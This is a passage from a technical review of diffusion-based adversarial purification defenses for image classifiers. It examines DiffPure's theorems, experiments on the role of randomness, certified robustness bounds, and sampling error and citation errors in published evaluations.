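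Results for ScoreOpt, which also purifies by optimizing the image, show how large such errors can be. Wesego and Rooshenas list its accuracy under PGD as about 65%, whereas Li and colleagues measured 13.28% with a longer attack and exact gradients, though with a different classifier. TARO's resistance to the low-frequency attack needs a similar test by another group, with a longer attack and exact gradients.

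## Theory and controlled experiments on where the robustness comes from

Under strong ℓ∞ attacks, DiffPure still labels a little under half of CIFAR-10 images correctly when it purifies each image once. Nie and colleagues attribute this robustness to the noise added before denoising, which they expect to wash out the attacker's change. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker with correct gradients can use the denoising itself to fool the classifier. Each group offers a theorem, but neither predicts how many images will still be classified correctly. Experiments that remove the randomness, or reveal it to the attacker, come closer to showing where the robustness comes from.

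### What the noising theorem proves

Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of attacked ones, and let p_t and q_t be the same distributions after noising up to time t. Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them never increases:

d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = −½ β(t) · E‖∇log p_t − ∇log q_t‖² ≤ 0

E is an average over noised clean images. The divergence shrinks as long as the two distributions have different scores. The proof consists of substituting an expression for how each distribution spreads over time into the derivative of the divergence, then integrating by parts.

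The theorem holds for almost any two distributions. Noise would also bring p and q together if p contained cats and q contained dogs, so the theorem can't distinguish removing an attack from losing the image's content. It also shows only that the divergence decreases, not how much is left at t*.

For a single image, the remaining divergence is easy to calculate. After noising, the clean image and its attacked version are two Gaussian distributions with the same spread and different centres, so

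KL = α‖δ‖² / (2(1 − α))

where δ is the attacker's change. The table applies this to a CIFAR-10 image when the attacker uses the full limit of 8/255 in every colour value. The last column gives the error rate of an ideal observer who knows both images and has to tell which one was noised.

| Noising time | Weight on the image | KL divergence | Observer's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 199 | practically zero |
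| 0.1 (DiffPure) | 0.95 | 52 | about 1 in 6 million |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 12 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 31% |

At DiffPure's setting, the attack remains almost perfectly detectable after the noise is added. Noise levels high enough to start hiding it also destroy much of the image. The theorem doesn't cover how the denoiser then affects the attack.

The theorem also treats the distribution of attacked images, q, as fixed, but an adaptive attacker who knows the defense chooses each image by observing the purifier's output. Denoising can't increase the divergence either, since it treats both inputs the same way, but an upper bound of 52 is far too loose to guarantee a correct label.

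The paper's other theorem does concern single images. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the purified image x̂ satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · C_s

Here γ is half the integral of β from 0 to t*, C depends on ρ and the number of colour values, and C_s bounds the size of the score. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the first two terms alone add up to about 15.5 when colour values run from 0 to 1. That would allow every value in the image to be off by about 71 levels out of 255, so the bound is compatible with any label.

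### What the opposing theorem adds to the chain rule

Kassis and colleagues begin with a formula for the output of a purifier whose score model is exact:

P(x̂ | x) ∝ p(x̂) · exp(−α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)))

A likely output of an exact purifier has to be both a plausible natural image and close to the input, so the purifier would almost never produce an unnatural image. A fair objection to the idea that purification always leads back to natural images is that the score model is itself a neural network with errors that an attacker can exploit.

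Their theorem states that an adaptive attack optimizes the whole denoising process. It describes the attacker as changing the score model's parameters at every step so as to maximize the expected probability of a wrong label. The actual weights never change. The "parameters" are the paper's notation for the way the same network responds to different inputs. Without that notation, the result is

∇E[M(f(x, ξ))] = E[Gᵀ c]

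where f is the purifier, ξ is all the noise it draws, and M is the classifier's probability for the correct label. G is the matrix of derivatives of the purifier, and c is the classifier's gradient at the purified image. The proof sketch rewrites the expected probability as an average over denoising paths and then moves the derivative inside the average. This is the chain rule plus a standard smoothness condition, and it is the quantity that EOT already estimates.

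The equation also holds for a purifier that only blurs the image and for an adversarially trained network with no purifier. An attacker can follow the gradient in every case, but the robust accuracies are very different. The equation also contains no perturbation limit, so it can't show whether 8/255 is enough to change the label or predict how often an attack will succeed. Kassis and colleagues' own attack left 39.45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly labelled under a majority vote of ten, but the theorem is equally consistent with 0% or 90%.

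The theorem is still a good reason to differentiate through the purifier instead of treating it as a fixed filter. Kassis and colleagues go further, claiming that the attack targets the score model rather than the classifier, but this doesn't follow from the equation because the gradient contains both G and c. One way to test the claim is to show the purified attack images to an unrelated classifier. If the denoiser had produced pictures of another class, the second classifier should make the same mistakes.

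### Denoising with and without noise

Nie and colleagues ran the earliest experiment on the role of randomness. They replaced DiffPure's noisy denoising with an ordinary differential equation that, for an exact score, gives the same distribution of images at every noise level:

dx = −½ β(t) [x + s(x, t)] dt

The deterministic sampler's equation removes the noise term from DiffPure's equation and halves the weight of the score. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 70.64% with the random sampler and 39.86% with the deterministic one. The suggested explanation is that the deterministic version is easier to attack because it contains much less randomness. It still has some, because both versions add fresh noise before denoising starts.

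Their comparison also includes Langevin sampling, which is random but no more robust. It follows the score function for clean images while adding noise, and it kept 38.54% accuracy. With the best settings from a search over 96 combinations, it added about as much noise in total as DiffPure adds before denoising. So noise alone doesn't produce high accuracy, even under this attack.

More accurate gradients shrink the gap in robust accuracy between the random and deterministic samplers from 31 points to 11. Lee and Kim's surrogate gradient cut the random sampler's robust accuracy to 46.84%, 24 points below what Nie and colleagues measured with the adjoint method. On a deterministic sampler, full backpropagation cut it to 35.96%, only four points below Nie and colleagues' figure. The adjoint method doesn't always work well on deterministic samplers, since it left accuracy at 70.47% when Lee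 and Kim tried it on theirs. Step size may explain part of the difference from Nie and colleagues' result, because Lee and Kim's sampler took only ten large steps.

| Attack | Noisy denoising | Deterministic denoising | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack, adjoint | 70.64% | 39.86% | 30.8 points |
| Lee and Kim, PGD, surrogate or exact | 46.84% | 35.96% | 10.9 points |
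| Li and colleagues, PGD, checkpointing | 45.83% | 41.21% | 4.6 points |
| Liu and colleagues, PGD, 200 steps | 41.02% | 36.23% | 4.8 points |

The four groups used different networks and numbers of denoising steps, so only differences within a row are meaningful. When the attack uses better gradients, adding noise during denoising raises accuracy under attack by about five to eleven points. This gain is small but appears in every test. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the noisy version was about two points less accurate on clean images.

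### Giving the attacker the defense's noise

Even when denoising is deterministic, the initial noise is still random. Liu and colleagues removed all the uncertainty by telling the attacker which random numbers the defense would draw. The attacker can then optimize the image against one known function, as with any deterministic classifier.

They used DiffPure's procedure with a smaller diffusion model and a WideResNet-28-10, and ran their usual 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10.

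| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added before denoising | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

In the second row, the attacker knows the initial noise and can plan around it, yet accuracy fell by only two points. This counts against the idea that the initial noise is what disrupts the attack. The 100 unknown draws during denoising were enough to protect most of the remaining images. When Liu and colleagues used a deterministic denoiser instead, revealing the initial noise removed nearly all the robustness, because nothing else was random.

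Revealing one kind of noise lowers robustness by 2 points and revealing the other lowers it by 12, but revealing both lowers it by 30, more than the two separate drops combined. Either source of noise can therefore largely substitute for the other, so a test that removes only one underestimates the role of randomness.

Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers mainly evade attacks through randomness and are poor at removing adversarial changes. The 16.80% figure supports the second claim, at least for their model. It is an upper bound, since 20 steps may not find every adversarial image. A real attacker could know the noise only by learning the random number generator's seed or internal state. The figure therefore measures the robustness a purifier would keep if its noise were public, not the robustness of DiffPure as normally run.

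### Whether the effect of randomness is gradient masking

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) independently ran a similar experiment. They fixed the random seeds so the purifier drew the same noise during the attack and the final test. They used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the first 200 ImageNet validation images.

| Dataset and attack | Random noise, one gradient | Random noise, 15 gradients averaged | Fixed noise |
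| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, BPDA | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

An undefended classifier keeps about 0% on CIFAR-10, so purification with fixed noise is worth 23.7 points. Liu and Wei call this the genuine part of the robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking caused by randomness. Formally, they write

robustness = robustness with fixed noise + remainder

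This is true by definition, because the remainder is whatever is left over. Its size depends on the attack used for comparison, and is 48 points against the single-gradient attack and 36 against the averaged one. The corresponding gap in Liu and colleagues' test was 30 points.

Liu and Wei's attack probably makes randomness look more important than it is. Each of its 40 steps was a thirtieth of the perturbation limit, so together they could move the image at most 1.3 times that limit. This is enough when the steps all point in nearly the same direction, as they do with fixed noise. With random noise, many steps cancel each other and the image may never reach the limit. The steps in Liu and colleagues' attack were about seven times larger relative to the limit, which may also explain why they found only 16.80% with known noise.

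The ImageNet figures are even less reliable. PGD required too much compute on ImageNet, so Liu and Wei used BPDA, which is a weak attack against diffusion purifiers. The true robust accuracy with fixed noise is therefore probably well below the reported 29.5%.

Both CIFAR-10 results are far below the 67% that Lucas and colleagues measured with fixed noise, which contradicts their conclusion that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising.

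It is less clear whether the remainder should be called gradient masking. Liu and Wei found that the attacker's changes for different draws of noise had little in common. Changes made for two fixed seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The averaged attack, EOT, had a similarity of 0.17 to the change that works best for a particular seed. Liu and Wei argue that EOT is a transfer attack, since it optimizes against the average over all noise but is tested against a single draw.

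A simple model shows how far averaging could go. Suppose the best directions for different draws share one common component and are otherwise unrelated, with a similarity of r between any two. The average of n such directions then has a similarity to the best direction for a new draw of

r / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.08, this gives 0.22 for 15 samples, fairly close to the measured 0.17. With unlimited samples it rises only to √r, or about 0.29. More samples would therefore help a little, but even a perfect average would point in a very different direction from the best attack on a single draw.

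That limit isn't a mistake by the attacker, because an attacker who doesn't know the noise has to choose a single image that works for as many draws as possible. There may be no image that works for many of them. If so, the protection is real, though it weakens each time the attacker resubmits the image.

Liu and colleagues tested this distinction. They restricted the defense to 128 known sets of noise and let the attacker average the gradient over all of them, which eliminated sampling error. On 128 images, the loss rose much less along the resulting direction than along one tailored to a single known set. This is evidence against the view that randomness only makes gradients hard to estimate. But each direction came from a single gradient step, and a longer attack might find a change that works for more of the noise sets.

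### Purified images are farther from the originals

Nie and colleagues describe purification as recovering the clean image. Liu and Wei measured the distance between the original and attacked images before and after purification, with colour values between 0 and 1.

| CIFAR-10 purifier | ℓ2 distance before | ℓ2 distance after | SSIM before | SSIM after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy denoising | 1.077 | 3.641 | 0.965 | 0.796 |
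| Deterministic denoising | 1.080 | 2.810 | 0.964 | 0.869 |

Purification with noisy denoising more than tripled the distance and lowered structural similarity (SSIM). On ImageNet, the distance grew from about 3.5 to 17.7. The same thing happened when random noise of the same size replaced the attack, so the purifier changes images whether or not they have been attacked.

This rules out a literal reading of "recovering the clean image", but it doesn't show that the purifier leaves the attack in place. A purifier can move an image a long way by redrawing the texture of a frog's skin, and the image will still show a frog. It is more useful to compare purified images that received the same noise. Liu and Wei added random changes with an average length of 1.004 to a clean image and purified all the altered copies with fixed noise. The outputs were 0.241 from their common centre, compared with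 3.282 when the noise varied. Purification moves images far from the original but, when the noise is fixed, pulls neighbouring inputs together.

The results also cast doubt on explaining robustness by how close the distribution of purified attack images is to that of clean images. Liu and Wei measured this closeness with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images using a neural network's features. Purification reduced the distance, as Nie and colleagues' theorem would suggest, but a smaller distance didn't mean more robustness. In a variant that skips the initial noise, raising the number of denoising steps from 20 to 150 increased the distance from 0.150 to 0.201, while robust accuracy with fixed noise rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns KL divergence rather than Fréchet distance, but they count against using it to explain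 robustness.

### How shrinking a change predicts accuracy

Liu and Wei's alternative explanation is compression, meaning how much the purifier shrinks small changes when its noise is fixed. They define the compression rate as

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where η is a small random change and f is the purifier with its noise fixed. A rate of 0.23 means that 23% of the change is left. For the classifier, an attack of 8/255 then resembles one of about 1.8/255.

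This gives a prediction that requires no attack on the purifier. For each purified clean image, they searched for the smallest adversarial change that fools the bare classifier, then counted how many images would still be classified correctly after a change of the reduced size.

| CIFAR-10 purifier, 100 steps | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy, fixed noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
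| Noisy denoising | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Noisy denoising without initial noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Deterministic denoising | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions rank the three purifiers correctly and are off by at most six points. They also suggest that much of the robustness with fixed noise comes from an ordinary classifier facing a weaker attack. This is hard to reconcile with Kassis and colleagues' claim that the attack works by corrupting the score model instead of fooling the classifier.

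When the noise is fixed, the version without initial noise is the most robust of the three. This is further evidence that the part of the robustness that doesn't depend on randomness comes from denoising rather than the initial noising. By itself, the initial noising shrinks a change to the input by only about 5%.

Liu and Wei attribute the compression to the score, which moves noisy images towards more probable ones. As in Nie and colleagues' Gaussian example, changes shrink most in directions where the data vary little, while changes that resemble natural variation mostly remain.

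The compression rate is an average over random changes, but an attacker looks for the changes that survive, which may explain why two of the three predictions are too high. The method looks less accurate on ImageNet, where it predicts 42.2% for the discrete noisy sampler. In Liu and Wei's fixed-noise test, accuracy there had already fallen to 29.5% under the weak BPDA attack. The setups may not match exactly, because accuracy on clean images differed between the two tests, but a stronger attack would widen the gap.

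### Guarantees that no attack can lower

Attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise, gives a lower bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the predicted label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The only uncertainty is statistical, because p comes from a finite sample.

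Ordinary classifiers do poorly on noisy images, so putting a denoiser in front of them raises p. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and guaranteed 71% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote. It reported an average improvement of 7% over earlier methods on ImageNet. Stronger attacks cannot lower these figures, because the proof covers every change within the radius.

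The radius is small by the standards of ℓ∞ attacks. Spread over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, a length of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ limit of only

0.5 / √3072 ≈ 0.0090 ≈ 2.3/255

This is less than a third of the usual 8/255. The mismatch is worse on ImageNet, where a radius of 0.5 covers only about 0.33/255 for a 224×224 image, a twelfth of the usual 4/255.

DiffPure's noise level is too low for a useful ℓ∞ guarantee on CIFAR-10. After correcting for the image's fading, the noise at t* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Even if the classifier labeled all 100,000 noisy copies correctly, the certified ℓ2 radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.65, which guarantees only about 3/255 in ℓ∞. Certifying 8/255 would require a t* of about 0.24, again with every copy labeled correctly.

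The guarantee also applies to the vote over many copies, while DiffPure normally purifies an image once. A related bound does cover a single purification. If DiffPure labels a clean image correctly with probability p, then after a change of length ‖δ‖ it is still correct with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The bound holds because everything DiffPure does after adding the initial noise depends only on the noisy image. For p = 99.9% and a change of length 0.5, the bound is 56%, but for the full ℓ∞ change it is practically zero. Unlike the KL theorem, it is a guarantee for an individual image under an adaptive attack, but only for changes much smaller than those in the ℓ∞ tests.

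Kassis and colleagues set certified defenses aside because these defenses need thousands of samples per image and cover only small ℓ2 changes. The computation is a serious obstacle for full DiffPure, which would take nearly six hours to purify 100,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 image at the speed Kassis and colleagues measured for batches of 128. Carlini and colleagues avoid most of this computation by denoising in a single step.

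## How the results were reported, compared and cited

Attacks on DiffPure are so slow that most of its published accuracies come from a few hundred images, and few papers estimate the error from using so few. Attacks with the same name can also differ greatly in strength, which makes comparisons with adversarial training less reliable.

### Sampling error in small test sets

Suppose a defense would classify a share p of all attacked images correctly. If an evaluator tests n randomly chosen images once each, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

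√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is about two percentage points for an accuracy of 70% measured on 512 images, and about three for 50% on 256 images. The true accuracy lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time.

| CIFAR-10 result, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | Accuracy | Images | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, full test set | 63.38% | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
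| ADP, Croce and colleagues | 33.7% | 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| DiffPure, Nie and colleagues | 70.64% | 512 | 2.0 points |
| DiffPure, Lee and Kim | 46.84% | 512 | 2.2 points |
| DiffPure, Kassis and colleagues | 48.05% | 256 | 3.1 points |
| DiffPure, Kang and colleagues | 46.88% | apparently 64 | 6.2 points |

Errors of this size matter more for small leads than for large drops in accuracy. In 2022, DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 led the best adversarially trained network by 5.4 points, or about 28 of 512 images. That lead is 1.9 standard errors if the two defenses fail on unrelated images, and more if they tend to fail on the same ones. The fall from 70.64% to 46.84% is about eight standard errors, so chance can't explain it.

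Many papers on new purifiers claim gains of only a few percentage points. Near 50% accuracy, a five-point difference between two defenses reaches two standard errors at about 800 images per defense, and a two-point difference at about 5,000. Fewer images are enough if both defenses are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same ones.

### What repeated runs leave out

Papers on randomized defenses often give a ± after the accuracy, calculated from repeated runs on the same images. Let p_j be the probability that image j survives one run. Then

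p(1 − p) = average of p_j(1 − p_j) + variance of p_j

The first term on the right is the random variation within a single run. The second comes from differences between images, and repeated runs don't show it because they use the same images. If half the images always survived the attack and the other half never did, every run would give exactly 50% and the ± would be zero, but a new set of 512 images would still typically shift the result by about two percentage points.

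Lee and Kim report 46.84% ± 1.44 for DiffPure, from five runs on a fixed set of 512 images. By the formula above, the choice of images adds about 1.7 points of error that the ± doesn't include. Averaging five runs reduces the error from variation between runs to about 0.6 points but leaves the 1.7 points unchanged, so the average has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

Croce and colleagues report 33.7% ± 0.54 for ADP, and this ± covers even less of the uncertainty. They attacked 1,000 images once and then purified the attacked images in five separate runs, so the ± also leaves out the randomness of the attack. The choice of images alone adds about 1.4 points of uncertainty.

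Kassis and colleagues say that omitting error bars is standard practice in the field, although Nie and colleagues report a spread, as do Lee and Kim. The computation required is a fair reason not to repeat an attack, but the standard error for a sample of images can be calculated from just the accuracy and the number of images.

### AutoAttack results for two kinds of defense

AutoAttack was designed mainly for deterministic classifiers, and Croce and colleagues warned in 2022 that it was not designed for defenses that adapt to each input at test time. It was therefore a strong test of the adversarially trained networks that Nie and colleagues compared with DiffPure, but a much weaker test of DiffPure itself.

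Lee and Kim also tested both kinds of defense with PGD. The table compares DiffPure with the networks that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2021 without extra real images.

| Classifier and defense | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 88.75% | 69.03% | 66.10% |
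| WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure | 90.43% | 51.13% | 66.06% |

Under AutoAttack, DiffPure and adversarial training are almost tied, even though the attack on DiffPure already used the better surrogate gradients. Under PGD, adversarial training leads by 18 to 19 points. An evaluator who replaced the adjoint gradients but kept AutoAttack would have concluded that DiffPure had lost its lead, but not that it had fallen behind adversarial training.

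The PGD column also compares results obtained under different conditions. PGD ran for 20 iterations on the adversarially trained networks and for 200 on the purifiers, where it averaged 20 gradients at each iteration. The adversarially trained networks are deterministic and don't need averaging, but their lower scores under AutoAttack show that 20 iterations of PGD missed some of their weaknesses.

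A fairer comparison uses the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has produced against each defense. For the WideResNet-28-10, this is 63.38% for adversarial training and 46.84% for DiffPure. For the WideResNet-70-16, Li and colleagues reported 45.83% for DiffPure, 20 points below adversarial training. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the best adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's comparison kept 39.11% accuracy, 11 points more than DiffPure under Kang and colleagues' attack.

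The test images differ too. Lee and Kim list AutoAttack scores of 66.56% and 65.87% for two other adversarially trained networks. Both exactly match the lowest known accuracies on the public RobustBench leaderboard, which uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Lee and Kim probably took the whole column from there, while their DiffPure scores come from 512 images. The smaller sample adds an error of about two points to a gap of 17 or more.

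DiffPure is more accurate on clean images, by 2.6 points with the smaller classifier and 1.7 with the larger, but it is far slower. Nie and colleagues found that it takes about 190 times as long as its classifier alone, whereas adversarial training adds nothing to classification time. Croce and colleagues found that ADP takes 176 times as much computation as its classifier alone, and they recommend weighing any gain in robustness against the extra computation.

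### Adding a purifier to a robust classifier

In Lee and Kim's tests, putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained network lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. The 69.03% matches their PGD score for the WideResNet-70-16 above, so the combination can also be compared with DiffPure using an ordinary classifier of the same size, which scored 51.13%. The combination is about seven points better than that. A paper that compares the combination only with purification alone will therefore report a gain, even though the defender would get higher robust accuracy by removing the purifier.

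The purifier in the combined test used only five denoising steps, but this probably explains little of the 11-point loss. With an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, Lee and Kim measured 44.77% for a five-step purifier, about two points lower than for the full DiffPure.

Croce and colleagues had found the same pattern in older defenses. Five of the nine test-time defenses they examined were built on an adversarially trained classifier. Four of the five lowered the classifier's robust accuracy, by between 1.0 and 5.5 points, and the fifth left it unchanged at 66.6%. This is probably because a robust classifier already tolerates most small changes, so the added defense has less to remove but still introduces errors of its own.

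### Guidance for evaluators

Evaluators had detailed advice before DiffPure appeared, and later papers adapted it to diffusion models.

| Issue | Croce and colleagues, 2022 | Lee and Kim, 2023 | Kassis and colleagues, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Through the full defense, with BPDA if that fails | Through the full defense, otherwise a surrogate | Exact, by checkpointing with recorded noise |
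| Randomness | Average gradients or fix the seed at each attack step | Average gradients | Average up to 128 gradients |
| Attack | Several kinds, including one designed for the defense | PGD instead of AutoAttack | AutoAttack, plus a low-frequency attack |
| Scoring | No specific rule | No specific rule | Worst-of-N or majority vote, applied at every step |

Some of the 2022 advice concerns AutoAttack's default of returning the original image when the attack fails or the classifier already mislabels the image. A researcher who transfers AutoAttack's output from a robust classifier to a new defense may therefore be testing mostly clean images. Croce and colleagues found that SODEF, the defense based on differential equations, had an accuracy of 60.9% on AutoAttack's transferred output, but 52.2% when they kept the most damaging change to every image, whether or not it had fooled the original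 classifier. The default hardly affected DiffPure's own transfer test, because AutoAttack had succeeded on every image that the classifier without purification got right.

They also tested a fixed seed on Mao and colleagues' randomized purifier, and its accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 56.4%. Liu and colleagues later revealed all of a diffusion purifier's noise to the attacker, and its accuracy fell by 30 points. A fixed-seed test takes little computation compared with averaging, and these two results show how well it can distinguish defenses that depend on randomness from those that don't.

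Lee and Kim's advice to prefer PGD over AutoAttack needs a qualification. Their AutoAttack run, with 100 steps and 20 averaged gradients per step, left ADP with 59.53% accuracy. Croce and colleagues had reduced ADP's accuracy to 33.7% using AutoAttack's version of PGD, with ten steps and 200 averaged gradients per step. Both attacks backpropagated through ADP directly and used 2,000 gradients per image per run. AutoAttack's adaptive step size therefore seems to work well on noisy defenses when each step averages enough gradients.

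None of the three sets of advice includes a minimum number of test images or a requirement to report sampling error. Kassis and colleagues say they chose "breadth over scale", testing several classifiers, purifiers and attacks on 256 images per dataset. This is a reasonable way to show that a weakness is widespread, but small differences between attacks are hard to interpret with so few images.

### RobustBench's rule against randomness

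Purifiers such as DiffPure are not eligible for *RobustBench*, the field's main leaderboard. To qualify, a classifier must have gradients that are generally nonzero, produce fully deterministic output, and run no optimization loop when classifying an image (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020).

They exclude random classifiers for three reasons. Averaging gradients often works but may not be enough, noisy gradients make standard attacks much less effective, and a label that changes between runs changes the definition of robust accuracy. The later disagreement between single-purification, worst-of-N and majority-vote scores supports the third reason.

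RobustBench's web page repeats the conditions and explains that defenses that don't meet them often make attacks harder without becoming much more robust. It exempts defenses with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing, from this criticism.

A version of DiffPure with permanently fixed noise would come much closer to qualifying for the leaderboard, since it is deterministic and its denoising is not an optimization loop in the usual sense. In Liu and colleagues' test, a purifier of this kind kept 16.80% accuracy when the attacker knew the noise. That would place it far below the leading networks on the leaderboard, which had already reached about 66% in 2021. The rule therefore doesn't exclude a strong deterministic defense, though it does leave out any real protection that randomness provides.

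The leaderboard's maintainers also added a warning to AutoAttack, which appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. They introduced it after finding a network on which Square, restarted 30 times, cut accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The warning doesn't appear when Square and the gradient-based attacks both fail, so DiffPure, on which Square was the weaker attack, would not have triggered it.

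The *RobustBench* paper says the maintainers will lift the restrictions once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded defenses. Such a test may be close for DiffPure, since several groups using different attack code now get single-purification accuracies between about 46% and 51%. But new purifiers keep introducing operations that need their own gradient code, as MimicDiffusion's missing guidance derivatives showed, and a standard attack can't cover all of them in advance.

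### A defense tested with its predecessor's attack

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (*Keep It Real*, 2025) criticize Lee and Kim for testing their own purifier, the gradual noise schedule, only with the attack that had broken DiffPure. They argue that an attack designed for the new defense would probably have reduced its accuracy further. Tramèr and colleagues had already circumvented thirteen defenses that had withstood their designers' attempts at adaptive attacks, showing that such attempts are often inadequate.

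The criticism is only partly right. Four of the six surrogates that Lee and Kim tried chained several rounds of purification, so they targeted the repeated purification that sets the schedule apart from DiffPure. But none covered all eight rounds, and their gradients were only approximate. Lee and Kim also ran Square Attack, which left 89.38% accuracy, and three attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, which left between 80.86% and 89.18%. Accuracy on clean images was 90.16%, so these four attacks had little effect and add almost nothing to the evidence.

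Räber and colleagues studied a related defense that compresses and reconstructs images before classifying them. They designed several attacks for it and found that models producing realistic images were harder to break. One such model, used with a ResNet-50 classifier, had 39.00% accuracy on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 4/255. They left out diffusion models because of the computation they require.

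Their tests use more images but shorter attacks than most work on DiffPure. With 50,000 images, the standard error of the 39.00% is only 0.2 points, but the attacks normally run for just ten iterations, and a large test set doesn't correct for an attack that stops too early. The compression models are deterministic, so attacking them takes fewer gradients than attacking DiffPure, but a longer attack on fewer images would be a useful check.

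### How later papers test and cite DiffPure

Eight of the papers discussed above, all from 2024 to 2026, describe their own attacks on diffusion purifiers in enough detail to compare: those by Kassis and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Song and colleagues, Liu and Wei, and Wesego and Rooshenas, as well as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. This is a convenience sample with many papers about attacks, so it probably makes the field's practice look better than it is.

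All eight papers except Song and colleagues' on MimicDiffusion ran an attack on DiffPure or a close variant instead of relying entirely on the accuracy reported in 2022. Five tried to use the full gradient in their main CIFAR-10 tests, although Kassis and colleagues later found a fault in the code for one of them, by Wang and colleagues. At least three papers state a rule for scoring repeated purifications, and all three rules differ.

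Four of the eight papers propose a new or retrained purifier, and their reported accuracies depend strongly on the gradients used. The table gives their main results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Purifier | Gradient in the main test | Reported robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADBM, Li and colleagues | Full, by checkpointing | 47.7% |
| Fine-tuned purifier, Liu and colleagues | Full, by checkpointing | 62.11% |
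| TARO, Wesego and Rooshenas | One-step approximation | 88.27% |
| MimicDiffusion, Song and colleagues | Guidance derivatives missing | 92.67% |

Later tests with better gradients lowered the high accuracies published for TARO and MimicDiffusion to 71.09% and 25.78%, the latter under a majority vote. MimicDiffusion has the highest published accuracy of these purifiers, but its retested accuracy is far below ADBM's. Four papers are too few to establish a general rule, and the purifiers themselves differ.

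Papers also introduce errors when citing earlier results. Wesego and Rooshenas's comparison, for example, uses an outdated ScoreOpt figure. Kassis and colleagues swapped the PGD results for DiffPure and GDMP from Wang and colleagues' tests, listing DiffPure's 31.05% under GDMP. This makes their improvement on DiffPure look larger and that on GDMP look smaller.

Summaries can also omit the conditions behind a number. In their list of contributions, Kassis and colleagues say their methods reduce the robustness of diffusion purification to about 0%. That figure is for their low-frequency attack, which has no pixel limit. Under the usual ℓ∞ limit and a majority vote of ten, DiffPure's robustness was 39.45% in the same paper. Räber and colleagues write that Lee and Kim "defeated" DiffPure, but Lee and Kim's attack left it with 46.84% accuracy, compared with about 0% for the same kind of classifier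 without a defense.
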